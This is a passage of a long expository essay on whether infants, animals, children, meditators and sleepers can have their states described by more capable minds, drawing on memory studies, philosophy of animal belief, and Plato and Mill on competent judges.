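Returning more faithfully to an infant's experience would require changing how the adult brain works, as well as activating the right neurons. An adult brain can apparently go back to storing memories somewhat as an infant's does. *Episodic memory development* reports that infant mice form less precise memories than adults and use more neurons in one part of the hippocampus to store each one, probably because the cells that restrain other neurons there are still immature. When researchers made those restraining cells less active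 in adult mice, the adults also stored memories in too many neurons and were poor at remembering which object had been where. This change is still far from recreating an infant's experience, which might also require suspending language, concepts and years of perceptual learning.

If a technique could suspend all of these for a minute, the person might be in an infant's state, but they couldn't recognise it as one or describe it at the time. They would have to do that afterwards, from memory. If their memory had also been working like an infant's, they might soon forget the experience, as they did the first time.

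The person would do better if the technique changed the rest of the brain but left their adult memory working. This might not alter the experience much, since people whose hippocampus is badly damaged still see, hear and feel. There is also some evidence that an adult brain can keep what it gets from a reactivated infant trace. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes an experiment in which animals whose infant memory was artificially reactivated in adulthood could later recall it naturally. The person would then have a recent memory of something close to an infant's state, but would have to interpret it with adult concepts and could misdescribe it.

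## Whether wordless memories can later be put into words

Young children often remember things before they learn the words for them. A two-year-old who can't yet say "green" may remember a green bottle and learn the word a few weeks later. If the child can then say that the bottle was green, a memory formed without words can later be put into words. If not, an early memory could remain intact and still be impossible to describe.

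Tulving's principle of encoding specificity gives a reason to expect that children will fail to put wordless memories into words later. It holds that a reminder works best when it matches the form in which a person stored the memory. A toddler who stores the look of a toy and the feel of a handle has stored nothing that resembles a spoken question about them. In 1995, Harlene Hayne and Carolyn Rovee-Collier suggested on similar grounds that children who had learned to talk would probably fail to retrieve their wordless memories. Lukowski, Phung and Milojevich (2015) describe a related hypothesis, that wordless cues such as sights and sounds call up most early memories and language becomes the main cue later in life.

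### The Magic Shrinking Machine

Simcock and Hayne (2002), in *Breaking the Barrier?*, investigated the question with a specially built toy, the Magic Shrinking Machine. Two experimenters took it to the homes of 80 children aged 27, 33 or 39 months. Each child learned to pull a lever that turned on some lights, take a toy from a large case, put it into the machine and turn a handle, which produced unusual sounds for about four seconds. The child then found a smaller but otherwise identical toy behind a door at the front. The children did this with seven toys and repeated it the next day. By then, children of every age could work the machine on their own.

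Parents marked which of 23 relevant words, such as "ball" and "turn", their child could say at the time. They filled in the same checklist when the experimenters came back, six months later for some children and a year later for the rest. The experimenters tested each child only once after this delay, so no earlier interview could have refreshed the memory.

The experimenters first asked the child to tell them everything about the game, then asked direct questions, such as what the toys were called. They also showed the child a photograph of the machine and asked if there was anything to add. Next, the child tried to pick out ten objects from the game, each from a set of four similar photographs. Finally, the experimenters brought in the machine, which had stayed outside until then, and asked the child to show them how it worked.

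| Test | Highest possible score | Average proportion | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-enacting the actions | 5 actions | 0.64 | About 3 |
| Recognising photographs | 10 photographs | 0.54 | About 5 |
| Describing the event | 23 items | 0.21 | About 5 |

A child who guessed at every photograph would score 0.25 on average, so the children remembered some of the objects. But they had also forgotten a good deal, since children of this age score over 0.80 on both wordless tests after one day. The 27-month-olds remembered less than the older children, and everyone did worse after a year than after six months.

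By the time of the test, children of all ages could say most of the 23 words. Simcock and Hayne compared what each child said, word for word, with the checklist from the time of the event. No child described the event using a word they couldn't say when it happened. But children did remember things they had no words for at the time of the event. Across all the groups, they recognised 36 such items in photographs and re-enacted 20 such actions. The youngest children accounted for 32 of these 56.

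Simcock and Hayne concluded that the children's verbal reports were "frozen in time", because they matched the children's language ability at the time of the event rather than at the test. Learning to talk hadn't cut the children off from their wordless memories, as the 1995 paper had predicted, but it hadn't enabled them to talk about those memories either. The researchers suggested that this could help explain infantile amnesia, if an experience has to be put into words to become part of a person's life story.

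By the time of the test, these children had most of the words they had lacked during the event. This doesn't fit the interpretation in a magazine report on the finding, *Infant Recall* (Selim, 2002), which said that memories from before age 3 may still exist and that people just lack the words to get at them. If memories stay "frozen in time", an adult's large vocabulary won't help them describe a memory from infancy. *Language and autobiographical memory development from 5 to 12 years* offers some evidence that vocabulary stops limiting memory reports in general. It found no significant link in early adolescence between children's language scores and how specific their memories were.

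### How surprising the zero is

A count of zero is good evidence that children can't do something only if they had many chances to do it. These children said little, reporting only about 5 of the 23 possible items. If each of the 56 items they recognised or re-enacted was a chance to use a new word, the expected number of new words depends on how often children would name such items if learning the names late made no difference.

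| Chance of naming each item | New-word reports expected | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 12 | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 6 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 3 | 6% |
| 2% | 1 | 32% |

The first row uses the average for all ages and all items, which is probably too high. More than half of the 56 items came from the youngest children, whose verbal recall was poorer. The words a two-year-old lacks may also be harder or rarer ones, which children seldom use even after learning them. Some children may still not have learned the missing words by the time of the test, and around 10 of the 36 photographs were probably lucky guesses. The calculation also treats the items as independent, but a shy child might name nothing at all. At a rate of 10%, the zero would still be strong evidence that words learned late are harder to apply, but at 5% or below it could be due to chance.

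Simcock and Hayne say that the children also often failed to use everyday words they had long known, even for things they clearly remembered. *Age-Related Changes in Verbal and Nonverbal Memory During Early Childhood*, also by Simcock and Hayne, similarly reports that what children said lagged behind what they remembered after only 24 hours, when their vocabulary can hardly have changed. A child's failure to name something therefore isn't enough to show that the memory is in a form that can't be put into words.

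The children's responses to the photograph of the machine support the same conclusion. While looking at it, they could have named the parts they saw without remembering anything, but they still used no new words. They may not have seen the point of listing the parts, or may have found older words easier to say.

The result also depends on the parents' checklists, which could be wrong in two ways. If a parent ticked a word that the child couldn't yet say, the word would count as old vocabulary and hide a later success, which could explain the count of zero. If a parent overlooked a word that the child could already say, the child's later use of it may have counted as a false success. Overlooked words can't explain the zero and, if anything, make it slightly odd, since a few oversights among so many children ought to have produced a few apparent new words. Judging by the degrees of freedom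 in the published statistics, which reflect the sample size, only about 53 of the 80 children had complete checklists for both occasions.

The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than "frozen in time". Children of this age seldom apply new words to old memories when someone simply asks them what happened, but it isn't clear that they can't.

### Children who found words later

In *Fragile But Real*, Morris and Baker-Ward (2007) avoided some of these problems by controlling when the children learned the words. They chose two-year-olds who had no colour words and taught each one to start a bubble machine by selecting a particular colour of bubble solution. Over the following weeks, the children did activities designed to teach them colour names. After two months, a significant proportion could use the new words to report the original event when the researchers prompted them with physical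 reminders of it in view.

This test is better for two reasons. The researchers selected children who lacked the whole family of words, so less depended on a parent's recollection of a long list. They also asked directly about one salient detail that the child had needed to make the machine work. A single clear success here would refute the claim that children can never put a wordless memory into words. Whether these were clear successes depends on what the reminders showed.

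In *Making the Past Present*, Bauer, Wenner and Kroupina (2002) studied toddlers' memories of specific events they had experienced at 13, 16 or 20 months old. They first tested the children 9 to 12 months later in one experiment and 1 to 3 months later in another. At that test, few children spontaneously said anything that showed they remembered. The researchers then asked all of the children about the events at age 3.

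At age 3, only one group gave verbal evidence of remembering the event: the children who had been 20 months old when it happened and had waited 9 to 12 months for their first test. The longer wait gave them more time to forget, but it also meant that they were 29 to 32 months old at that test. The 20-month-olds in the other experiment were first tested at 21 to 23 months, when they were less fluent. The older children may have been able to put the event into words at their first test. At age 3, they could then have been remembering that test, or what they said during it, as well as the original event.

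Lukowski and colleagues take Bauer's studies as evidence that memories stored without language can later be put into words, and cite Simcock and Hayne's experiment as the exception. Simcock and Hayne objected that the earlier studies in this series tested children with the original objects in front of them, so a child who said "ball" might have been talking about the ball on the table.

In *Magic memories*, Jack, Simcock and Hayne (2012) tested memory over a much longer period. They interviewed 46 children 24 hours after a unique event and again six years after it. The children had been 27 to 51 months old when they took part. Nine of them, about a fifth, could describe the event at the second interview, including two who had been under 3 when it happened. Because the researchers had staged the event, they could check the children's accounts, unlike those of the BBC listeners who claimed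 to remember their prams.

In Live Science's *Some Preteens Remember Being 2*, Fiona Jack mentions family stories and pictures as a reason to doubt very early memories. These are less likely to explain memories of a novel toy, though parents could still have talked about the visit.

These nine cases show that children can still talk about a few early memories years later, but not that they put wordless memories into words. Most children over 27 months can already talk about some of what they see, and these children had been asked to describe the event the day after it happened. Six years later, they could have been drawing on words they already had when it happened.

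### Translating a memory or describing a reminder

A child could come to use a new word for an old event in two ways. In *translation*, the child recalls a detail that is no longer present and applies the new word to it. In *re-description*, the child sees an object from the event and describes what is in view.

Suppose a child in the bubble experiment could see several coloured bottles. The child might recognise, without words, the one that had made the machine work, and then name its colour by looking at it. The child would have used memory to choose the bottle, but not to tell that it was green. If the colour wasn't in view, the child must have remembered it or guessed.

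An experiment could separate the two by hiding the detail the child has to report. Researchers would choose children who can't name any of four colours, then randomly assign each child one of those colours for the liquid that makes a machine work. Later, they would teach the children the colour words using unrelated objects and test that each child could use them. Different groups would then answer the same question, "What colour made it go?", with different things in view.

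| What the child can see | If the child can translate | If the child can only re-describe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the event | Better than chance, if the question is a good enough reminder | At chance |
| The machine, with no coloured parts or liquid | Better than chance | At chance |
| The machine and all four liquids | Better than chance | Better than chance |

In the middle row, which is the decisive one, the machine could remind the child of the event but would give no clue to the colour. If all 40 children guessed, each would have a one in four chance of being right, so about 10 would be correct. The chance of 18 or more being correct would be only about 0.5%. Afterwards, researchers would ask every child to point to the liquid they had used, to separate children who had forgotten the colour from those who remembered it but couldn't name it.

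Children might well succeed with the colourless machine and fail with nothing in view. That would mean they can put a wordless memory into words but need something other than words to retrieve it. The existing results fit this account, since children used new words when they had physical reminders but not when they had only questions and a photograph. However, the results also fit the possibility that children were describing the reminders rather than their memories.

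### What a name leaves out

Even if a child later put a wordless memory into words, the words would convey little about the child's earlier state. A child who correctly says "green" tells the listener which of four liquids was in the machine. The experimenter, who was in the room, could have said the same thing without knowing anything about how the event felt to the child.

Simcock and Hayne gave a point for each new piece of information, such as "There was a ball" or "We made things smaller". This suited their aim of measuring memory of an event, but a child would get the same point whether the noises had been delightful or frightening, and whether the child had thought that the toy shrank or that someone had swapped it for another.

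The new word may also group things in a way the child didn't at the time. "Green" covers limes, grass and many shades in between. A two-year-old without the word may have remembered one particular shade, or noticed only that the liquid matched a favourite cup. Calling the liquid green is accurate but loses the exact shade, as happens whenever people put an experience into words. It also adds a category that may have played no part in the original experience.

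Researchers could try the same method with words for feelings. They could find children who had been startled by the machine but didn't yet know the word "scared", teach them the word, and ask about the machine months later. A video of the child's face at the time would provide a rough check, much weaker than a bottle of green liquid that everyone can see, because a face can show alarm without showing exactly what the child felt.

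## Describing states that lack the describer's concepts

A child can learn the word "scared" and later try using it to describe an old memory. A dog will never do this, so a person describing what a dog is thinking has to supply all the words, and those words express human concepts.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm gave a well-known example in the 1970s. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which heads for an oak but swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, puts its paws on the oak's trunk and barks up at the branches. People watching from a window say that the dog thinks the cat is in that oak tree. Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right. But the word "oak" classifies trees by species, and a dog presumably doesn't have that classification.

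### What the dog thinks about the tree

Davidson (1982), in *Rational Animals*, doubted that the people at the window had identified any belief. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. A person could believe the cat is in the tree under one of these descriptions and not the others, but it's hard to see what would make that true of the dog.

The watchers could say that they used "that oak" only to point at the tree, as someone might truthfully say that a baby is staring at a Rembrandt. Davidson's answer is that the dog must still think of the tree in some way or other:

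1. To have a belief about a tree, a creature has to think of it under some description, such as "tree".
2. A description gets its meaning from many other beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and can burn. No single belief is essential, but the creature needs plenty of them, and most must be true.
3. Nobody knows how to tell whether a dog has such beliefs.
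4. Nobody is therefore justified in saying that the dog believes something about a tree.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog called Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone and starts digging at the spot. Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya would fool him. Stich points out that people would hesitate to say that a human who was incurably ignorant in these ways had beliefs about bones.

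The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that animal psychologists might eventually discover the exact content of a dog's beliefs. Stich imagines that they succeed in listing every combination of shape, texture and chemistry that makes Fido treat something as a bone. They still couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. In Stich's view, people can put a creature's belief into words only if they share a large network of related beliefs with it.

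Stich's final answer to whether animals have beliefs paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." A dog has states that arise from perception and combine with desires to produce action, as beliefs do, but nobody can state their content. Stich thinks the everyday concept of belief doesn't settle whether such states count as beliefs.

Davidson went further and argued that creatures without language have no beliefs. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the argument in three steps. A creature with hopes, fears or similar attitudes must have beliefs; a creature with beliefs must have the concept of a belief; and only a creature with language can have that concept. Davidson supported the second step with the example of surprise. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because he realises that his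 belief was false.

Roskies objects that most children can't pass standard tests of understanding false beliefs until about age four, though two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If the tests are accurate, these children have beliefs without the concept of a belief. If the tests are too hard and much younger children have the concept, then language isn't necessary for it. Davidson may have meant a simpler concept, the idea that things can be other than they seem. Roskies replies that infants show surprise without language. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, 5-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen one after the other, and looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one.

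The looking times are weaker evidence than Roskies suggests. An infant's brain could register a mismatch without the infant thinking that it had been wrong, and only that thought is surprise in Davidson's sense. But Davidson also has to explain why a creature without words could not have that thought. His main reason is that people learn that the world is independent of them by communicating about it. Roskies notes that they might learn this equally well by acting on things together.

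### Describing a belief by what the animal does

Stich's imagined list of properties succeeds as a description of Fido's thought, even though it fails as a translation. Anyone who had the list would know which objects Fido treats as bones, which ones fool him and which ones he ignores, and would know this more exactly than someone who could only say "Fido thinks it's a bone".

Starzak and Newen (2020), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, defend descriptions of this kind. They point out that people accept rough descriptions of each other's beliefs all the time. In an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home in tears after his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican, but the sentence still explains why he is crying.

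Starzak and Newen judge whether an animal has anything like a belief by whether it can use the same information for different purposes. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they detect a certain acid, so this response gives no reason to think they believe anything about death. The piping plover, a small shorebird, lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. It can learn that particular people are harmless, but it uses this knowledge only to decide whether to pretend to be injured. Vervet monkeys' responses to eagles, snakes and leopards are similarly fixed, but the monkeys use what they know about each other's relationships in many ways. Starzak and Newen conclude that states can be more or less like beliefs. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), chimpanzees, crows, scrub jays and some dogs have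 beliefs on this account.

The same approach can narrow down what an animal believes. Suppose a dog watches its owner put a treat in a blue box on the left side of a room, with a yellow box on the right. While the dog is outside, the owner swaps the boxes and removes any trace of smell. If the dog then searches on the left, it was tracking a place, and if it goes to the blue box, it was tracking a particular object or colour. The owner can then check whether the dog stops searching after seeing someone remove the treat, and whether it avoids the box when a larger dog is nearby.

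None of these tests requires the dog to have the human concepts of a box or a treat. They also partly answer Davidson's question about the oldest tree. If nothing the dog does depends on a tree's age, we have no reason to include age in the description. Some choices between descriptions will remain open, such as whether the dog expects food or something that smells right, and further tests can settle a few of them. The rest may be differences between human words that correspond to no difference in the dog.

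Davidson warned that someone who didn't know how a heat-seeking missile works might explain its path in the same way, by saying that it wants to destroy the plane. The comparison is less damaging than it first seems, because the missile does only one thing with its information, while the dog in the example uses the treat's location in several ways and stops relying on it when the evidence changes.

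Stich also worries that a state can't be true or false if nobody can put its content into words. But the dog's search succeeds if the treat is on the left and fails otherwise, which gives the state something close to a condition for being true. Davidson himself later wrote that people have ways of describing mindless nature and ways of describing thought, but no way of describing what lies between.

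### One concept where adults have two

Children share far more concepts with adults than dogs do, and they can answer questions. But they may use a familiar word with a meaning that no adult word has.

In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) investigated what 78 children aged 3 to 9 understood by size, weight and density. Adults distinguish how heavy an object is from how heavy it is *for its size*, which depends on what it is made of. The children did a range of tasks, none of which required measuring or knowledge of units.

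They needed many tasks because a single mistake can have several explanations. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had found that some children thought popcorn became heavier when it popped, because it got bigger. A child who says this may have no concept of weight, may have a single concept covering size and weight, or may have both concepts and believe that bigger things always weigh more. Smith and colleagues therefore set several conditions for saying that a child has one concept where adults have two:

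- The child never uses the two parts separately in a systematic way.
- In some situations, the child applies both parts to the same problem, in no consistent pattern.
- The child never connects the two parts to different ideas, and has no beliefs about how they are related.

The youngest children distinguished weight from size but showed no sign of a concept of density. Between about 5 and 7, children applied "heavy" both to heavy things and to things that were heavy for their size. By 8 or 9, they had separate concepts of weight and density and treated weight as a basic property of matter.

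TERC, an American organisation that studies science teaching, describes a later task in *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material*. Children compare same-sized cylinders of brass, aluminium and a hard plastic, and learn that brass is the heaviest kind of material. They then answer questions about different amounts of these materials. Suppose a child sees a small piece of brass weighing 85 grams and a large piece of aluminium weighing 270 grams. The child's answers should depend on which concepts the child has.

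| What the child has | Which piece is heavier? | Which is made of the heavier kind of stuff? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts of weight and density | Aluminium | Brass |
| A concept of weight only | Aluminium | Aluminium |
| One concept covering both | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |

An adult can't translate the third child's word. "Heavy" and "dense" are each too narrow, and "heavy or dense" covers the right objects but expresses the thought of someone who has both concepts and joins them. The adult can still describe how the child uses the word. The child calls things heavy when they press hard on the hand or weigh a lot for their size, doesn't notice that an object can do one without the other, and expects heavy things to behave alike.

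This description also explains things the child says that would otherwise seem foolish. According to TERC's *The Child's Ideas for Grade 3, 2. Investigating Weight*, children judge weight mainly by how heavy something feels. They may therefore say that two clay balls of different sizes weigh the same because both feel light, or that a ball's weight changes when someone flattens it. TERC also reports that when researchers asked third graders (aged about 8) about a piece of clay too small to see, more than half said that it couldn't exist or that it would have no weight and take up no space. Only 7% said it would have both weight and size. If weight is how heavy something feels, it makes sense that a piece too small to feel would weigh nothing.

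Adults can experience part of what unifies the child's concept. If they lift a small metal weight and a large empty box that weigh the same, the metal feels heavier. This single impression depends on both weight and size, though adults have learned not to trust it.

Adult scientists once had undivided concepts of this kind. In the seventeenth century, members of the Florentine Academy were among the first to use thermometers systematically, but they had a single concept where later scientists had two, heat and temperature. Joseph Black separated them in the eighteenth century. Smith and colleagues follow the historian Thomas Kuhn in denying that the older concept was inherently vague or muddled. It worked within its users' theory and led to confusion only when they applied it to certain cases. A modern historian can explain how the Florentines used their word, but the explanation takes a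 paragraph.

The evidence about children leaves some doubt, because adults also make mistakes about density. Kloos (2010) argues that such mistakes come from competition between the task's immediately available features, so a child who knows the difference between two ideas might still mix up the answers. Using many different tasks reduces this risk, because they are less likely to all mislead children in the same way.

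Shared words can also hide differences in concepts. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, reports that 4- and 5-year-olds typically don't realise that all animals have babies. Their concepts of "animal" and "baby" therefore seem to lack a connection that adults take for granted. An adult who hears a 4-year-old call a puppy a baby will probably assume the child means what an adult would.

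### Experience with almost nothing in it

An adult who has all the relevant concepts may also be in a state that makes little use of them. Some meditators say they have been awake and aware, but of nothing in particular. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* reports that experiences with reduced content also occur when people fall asleep, wake from anaesthesia or undergo sensory deprivation. People in these states may lose their sense of time, space, body or self. Researchers call an experience with the least possible content a *minimal phenomenal experience*, though they disagree about what that minimum is.

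In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) asked meditators around the world about experiences of "pure awareness". The online survey ran in five languages from January to March 2020. Participants answered 92 questions by marking a point on a line. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. The median age was 52, and 77% of participants meditated regularly, most often in the Vipassana and Zen traditions.

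The researchers then grouped questions that each person tended to answer similarly, and settled on 12 themes. Some concern things that people may or may not notice in the state, such as time, effort, desire, thoughts and bodily sensations. Others concern qualities such as peace, bliss, silence, luminosity and wakefulness. Together, the themes accounted for 44% of the variation in people's answers, and the 12-theme model fitted the data only moderately well.

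These results describe the state in more detail than the phrase "pure awareness" does, but they don't show that the state itself has 12 parts. People who attend the same retreats and read the same books may give similar answers because they have learned the same words. Respondents are also asked to mark on a line how luminous the experience was, although someone who has just had a nearly empty experience is unlikely to have been wondering about that.

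Metzinger later collected people's own descriptions for his book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), which draws on more than 500 reports from meditators in 57 countries. People writing freely don't have to choose a point on a scale, though they still have to choose words. Metzinger has noted an oddity in the most extreme reports, in which someone says, in effect, "I remember an experience in which I did not exist." If no sense of self was present, it's unclear why the memory seems to be about the person's own past.

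### Whether "I slept well" reports a memory

Philosophers in classical India argued about a more ordinary report of this sort. A person wakes from dreamless sleep and says, "I slept well, and I knew nothing." Evan Thompson explains the dispute in "Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness" (2015). For followers of Advaita Vedānta, the sleeper is remembering:

1. People can remember only what they have experienced.
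2. On waking, the person remembers having slept peacefully and known nothing.
3. The person must therefore have experienced this peaceful ignorance during sleep.
4. So some form of awareness continues in dreamless sleep.

The Nyāya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, rejected the second premise. On its view, the person feels rested, realises that time has passed and finds no memories from that time, and so infers that they slept well and were aware of nothing.

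Advaitins replied that failing to remember an experience is poor evidence that it didn't happen, because people constantly forget things they have perceived. A follower of Nyāya could add that sleepers lack the working senses and attention that awareness requires. But Advaitins asked how anyone could know this without already assuming that sleepers are unaware. The challenge was fair when sleepers' reports were almost the only evidence. It is weaker now that researchers can record brain activity during sleep, although they still need reports to find out which activity accompanies experience.

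Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016), in "Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?", suggest that the question is too coarse. They describe a dream as an experience of being in a scene, so someone in dreamless sleep might still have an isolated image or thought, feel something in their body, or perhaps be aware without any object or sense of self. Much dreamless sleep could therefore include experience even if the Advaita argument is wrong.

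In newer studies, researchers have woken people repeatedly during the night. Francesca Siclari and colleagues (2017), in "The Neural Correlates of Dreaming", asked sleepers what had been going through their minds just before they woke. Sometimes people described an experience, sometimes they said there had been nothing, and sometimes they were sure they had been experiencing something but couldn't say what. Cases of this last kind are sometimes called "white dreams". Reports of dreaming were associated with less slow-wave activity in an area towards the back of the brain. Peter Fazekas, Georgina Nemeth and Morten Overgaard (2019) point out that white dreams may have been faint or indistinct from the start, rather than vivid dreams that people forgot.

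Someone who reports having slept deeply may have spent much of that time dreaming, so the report is not reliable evidence that they experienced little. Aurélie Stephan and colleagues (2021) woke 30 people a total of 787 times and asked how deep their sleep had felt. Good sleepers rated it lightest during the first two hours of non-REM sleep, when the brain's slow waves are usually strongest, and deepest in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common.

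In "Nothingness Is All There Is" (2022), Adriana Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues interviewed 18 people who said they had been aware during sleep, but not of any ordinary object. In 12 of the experiences, the researchers identified a phase that participants called "nothingness". Participants said they had no body but were still somewhere, found the state fairly pleasant, and knew they were in it as it happened. The experience they described still had some content. Because the study relied on interviews about past experiences, it doesn't show which stage of sleep they were in.

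### What remembering and reporting add

Someone who says "There was no time" could be describing very different states. They might have had a definite feeling of timelessness. They might have had an experience that included nothing about time, and worked out on waking that time had been missing. Or they might have had an ordinary sense of time but no memory of it. A listener can't tell from the sentence which of these happened, and the speaker may not know either.

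Meditators and sleepers have trouble describing states that are supposed to lack concepts such as time and self, because they have to compare these states with ordinary experience to say what was missing. The comparison uses those same concepts. Remembering the state as an event in one's own life also places it in time and attributes it to a self. If the person had made the comparison during the experience, the experience would have included the thoughts needed to make it.

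A report of a state can be true even if it uses concepts the person lacked while in that state. A person who looks at a blank photograph can correctly say that it shows no trees, though nothing in the photograph represents the absence of trees. In the same way, a person who wakes up can correctly say that they had no sense of self while asleep, if they have good enough evidence that it was missing. But they usually have only a memory to examine, rather than a record like the photograph, and they may have had a sense of self and forgotten it along with everything else.

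Researchers can reduce the problem without removing it. Waking people and questioning them immediately gives them less time to forget or embellish. Some people can move their eyes in an agreed pattern during a lucid dream, and researchers could try something similar with people who claim to be aware in dreamless sleep. But the sleeper would have to remember the instructions and decide to follow them, which would add the kind of thought that the state is said to lack.

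### States on the borderline of consciousness

All of these reports assume that there was either an experience or none. In "Borderline Consciousness" (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that some states fall in between, so that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the creature is having an experience. This is different from having a very faint experience, since someone who can barely hear a distant bell is definitely hearing it.

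His argument proceeds by elimination:

1. Either nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious things, or there are borderline cases.
2. Some things are conscious, such as people who are awake.
3. Some things are not, unless a great deal of ordinary science and common sense is mistaken.
4. A sharp line is implausible, because evolution, the growth of a brain before birth and waking from sleep all seem to involve long series of small changes.
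5. There are therefore borderline cases.

If he is right, some people who wake up unsure whether they were experiencing anything may be unsure because there was no definite answer to remember, rather than because they forgot it.

Michael Antony argued in 2008 that the concept of a conscious state cannot have borderline cases, because nobody can conceive of one. People can easily picture a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. But when they try to picture a state halfway to being conscious, they imagine either a dim experience, which is still an experience, or nothing.

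Schwitzgebel replies that this test is unfair. People imagine a state from the inside by trying to call up what it is like to be in it, and if they succeed, they are definitely having an experience. The method would therefore miss borderline states even if they were common, much as a flash camera can't photograph a dark room as it looks in the dark. This answers the objection that borderline cases are impossible, but failing to imagine them isn't evidence that they exist either.

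The argument for borderline states of consciousness therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, and small changes can have sudden effects. For instance, the brain response that Kouider and colleagues measured in infants increased abruptly once a face had been on screen for long enough. If consciousness arises through such jumps, there may be very few borderline states. But a jump in brain activity still takes time and involves many neurons, so it probably has a middle in which only some of the change has happened. This gives anyone who thinks consciousness depends entirely on brain activity good reason to expect a few borderline states. But if consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world, over and above brain activity, it could appear all at once at an exact point during the change.

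## Whether the more capable mind is a fair judge of the less capable one

A person who describes a dog's thoughts or a dreamless sleep has to use concepts that were not part of that state. Some philosophers have argued that the more capable mind is still the better judge, because it has experienced both conditions and the less capable mind has experienced only one. Their examples are about pleasure, but the argument could also apply to fear, confusion or any other state a simpler mind can be in.

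### The judge who knows both sides

In Book IX of *The Republic*, Plato divides people into lovers of wisdom, lovers of honour and lovers of gain. Each says that his own life is the most pleasant. The lover of gain sees no point in learning unless it brings in money, and the lover of honour thinks that learning that brings no distinction is "all smoke and nonsense".

Plato's Socrates proposes to use experience, wisdom and reasoning to settle whether lovers of gain, honour or wisdom have the most pleasant life. Everyone has tasted the pleasures of gain since childhood, and all three kinds of people receive honour when they succeed at what they aim for. Only the philosopher also knows the pleasure of discovering the truth. Socrates concludes that the philosopher, who ranks his own life first, is the best judge.

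But the philosopher has always cared more about truth than about the money he made, so a good profit may please him much less than it pleases a person who has worked for it all year and thinks of little else. His skill in reasoning makes him a good judge of arguments about pleasure, but it doesn't give him the money-maker's enjoyment.

John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had said that a moral theory based on pleasure was fit only for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both kinds can tell which is better:

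1. If almost everyone who knows two pleasures prefers one of them, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable.
2. People who know both kinds of pleasure equally well, and can enjoy both equally, strongly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties.
3. Socrates is a person of this kind. If a fool or a pig disagrees with him, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".
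4. It is therefore "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

The obvious problem with the third premise is that Socrates has never been a pig. He has eaten well and dozed in the sun, but always as a human with plans, memories and a language. His experience shows only what such things are like for him, as Nagel said of imagining a bat's life. In a thought experiment about Mill, the philosopher Roger Crisp (1997, *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*) asks the reader to choose between the life of the composer Haydn and an enormously long life as an oyster. He compares the oyster's mild pleasure to floating drunk in a warm bath, so a reader who turns down the oyster's life has judged a human state.

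The fool is a fairer comparison, because Socrates was once an ignorant child. But adults remember almost nothing of their first years and can no longer make some of the distinctions that infants make.

Even someone who remembers an old pleasure well may no longer be able to have it. Suppose a student loves instant coffee and later trains as a professional taster. She now notices that the same coffee is stale and burnt. When she says that good coffee is better, she is comparing it with instant coffee as it tastes to her now. By Mill's rule she isn't a competent judge, because she can no longer enjoy both equally.

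Mill discounts the judgment of people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones. He says they do so from weakness of character, or because they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasures. He compares this capacity to a tender plant that dies without care. He doesn't consider that a scholar might lose the capacity for simple pleasures in the same way.

Mill also observes that few people would agree to become an animal, even if they were guaranteed all the pleasures an animal can have. Their reluctance is good evidence of what people want but weak evidence about the animal's pleasures. A mother might refuse because she would stop caring about her children. Her refusal comes from the preferences she has now, just as a vampire's approval of being a vampire comes from preferences acquired by becoming one.

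Mill answers the objection that pigs seem happier than philosophers by distinguishing happiness from contentment. He says that a creature with little capacity for enjoyment is easily satisfied, so a pig may be getting everything it wants and still be missing a great deal.

Mill's best defence is that nobody else could judge. To find out which of two pains is worse, people have to ask someone who has felt both, and he thinks the same is true of pleasures. If Socrates can't judge because he has only partial experience of the pig's pleasures, the pig can't either, because it has no experience of his.

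This argument is strong when both experiences occur within one ordinary life, as when someone who has had both toothache and migraine compares them. It gets weaker as the two minds grow further apart, because the judge has less experience of what the other mind's states are like. Even the best available judge can be unreliable. Although nobody can check Socrates's verdict on the pleasures of a pig, psychologists can check how well people judge someone who knows less than they do, as long as the questions have known answers.

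### Tappers, listeners and a hidden violin

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a Stanford psychology doctoral student, asked people to choose from a list of 25 well-known songs, including "Happy Birthday to You", and tap the song's rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, one of many retellings of her thesis, listeners identified three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. Another account with the same title reports that the tappers had predicted 50%.

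Listeners would have done slightly better by picking a title at random from the list of 25, which gives a 4% chance of being right. They evidently learned almost nothing from the taps. But a tapper hears the melody in their head while tapping, and the taps seem to follow it clearly.

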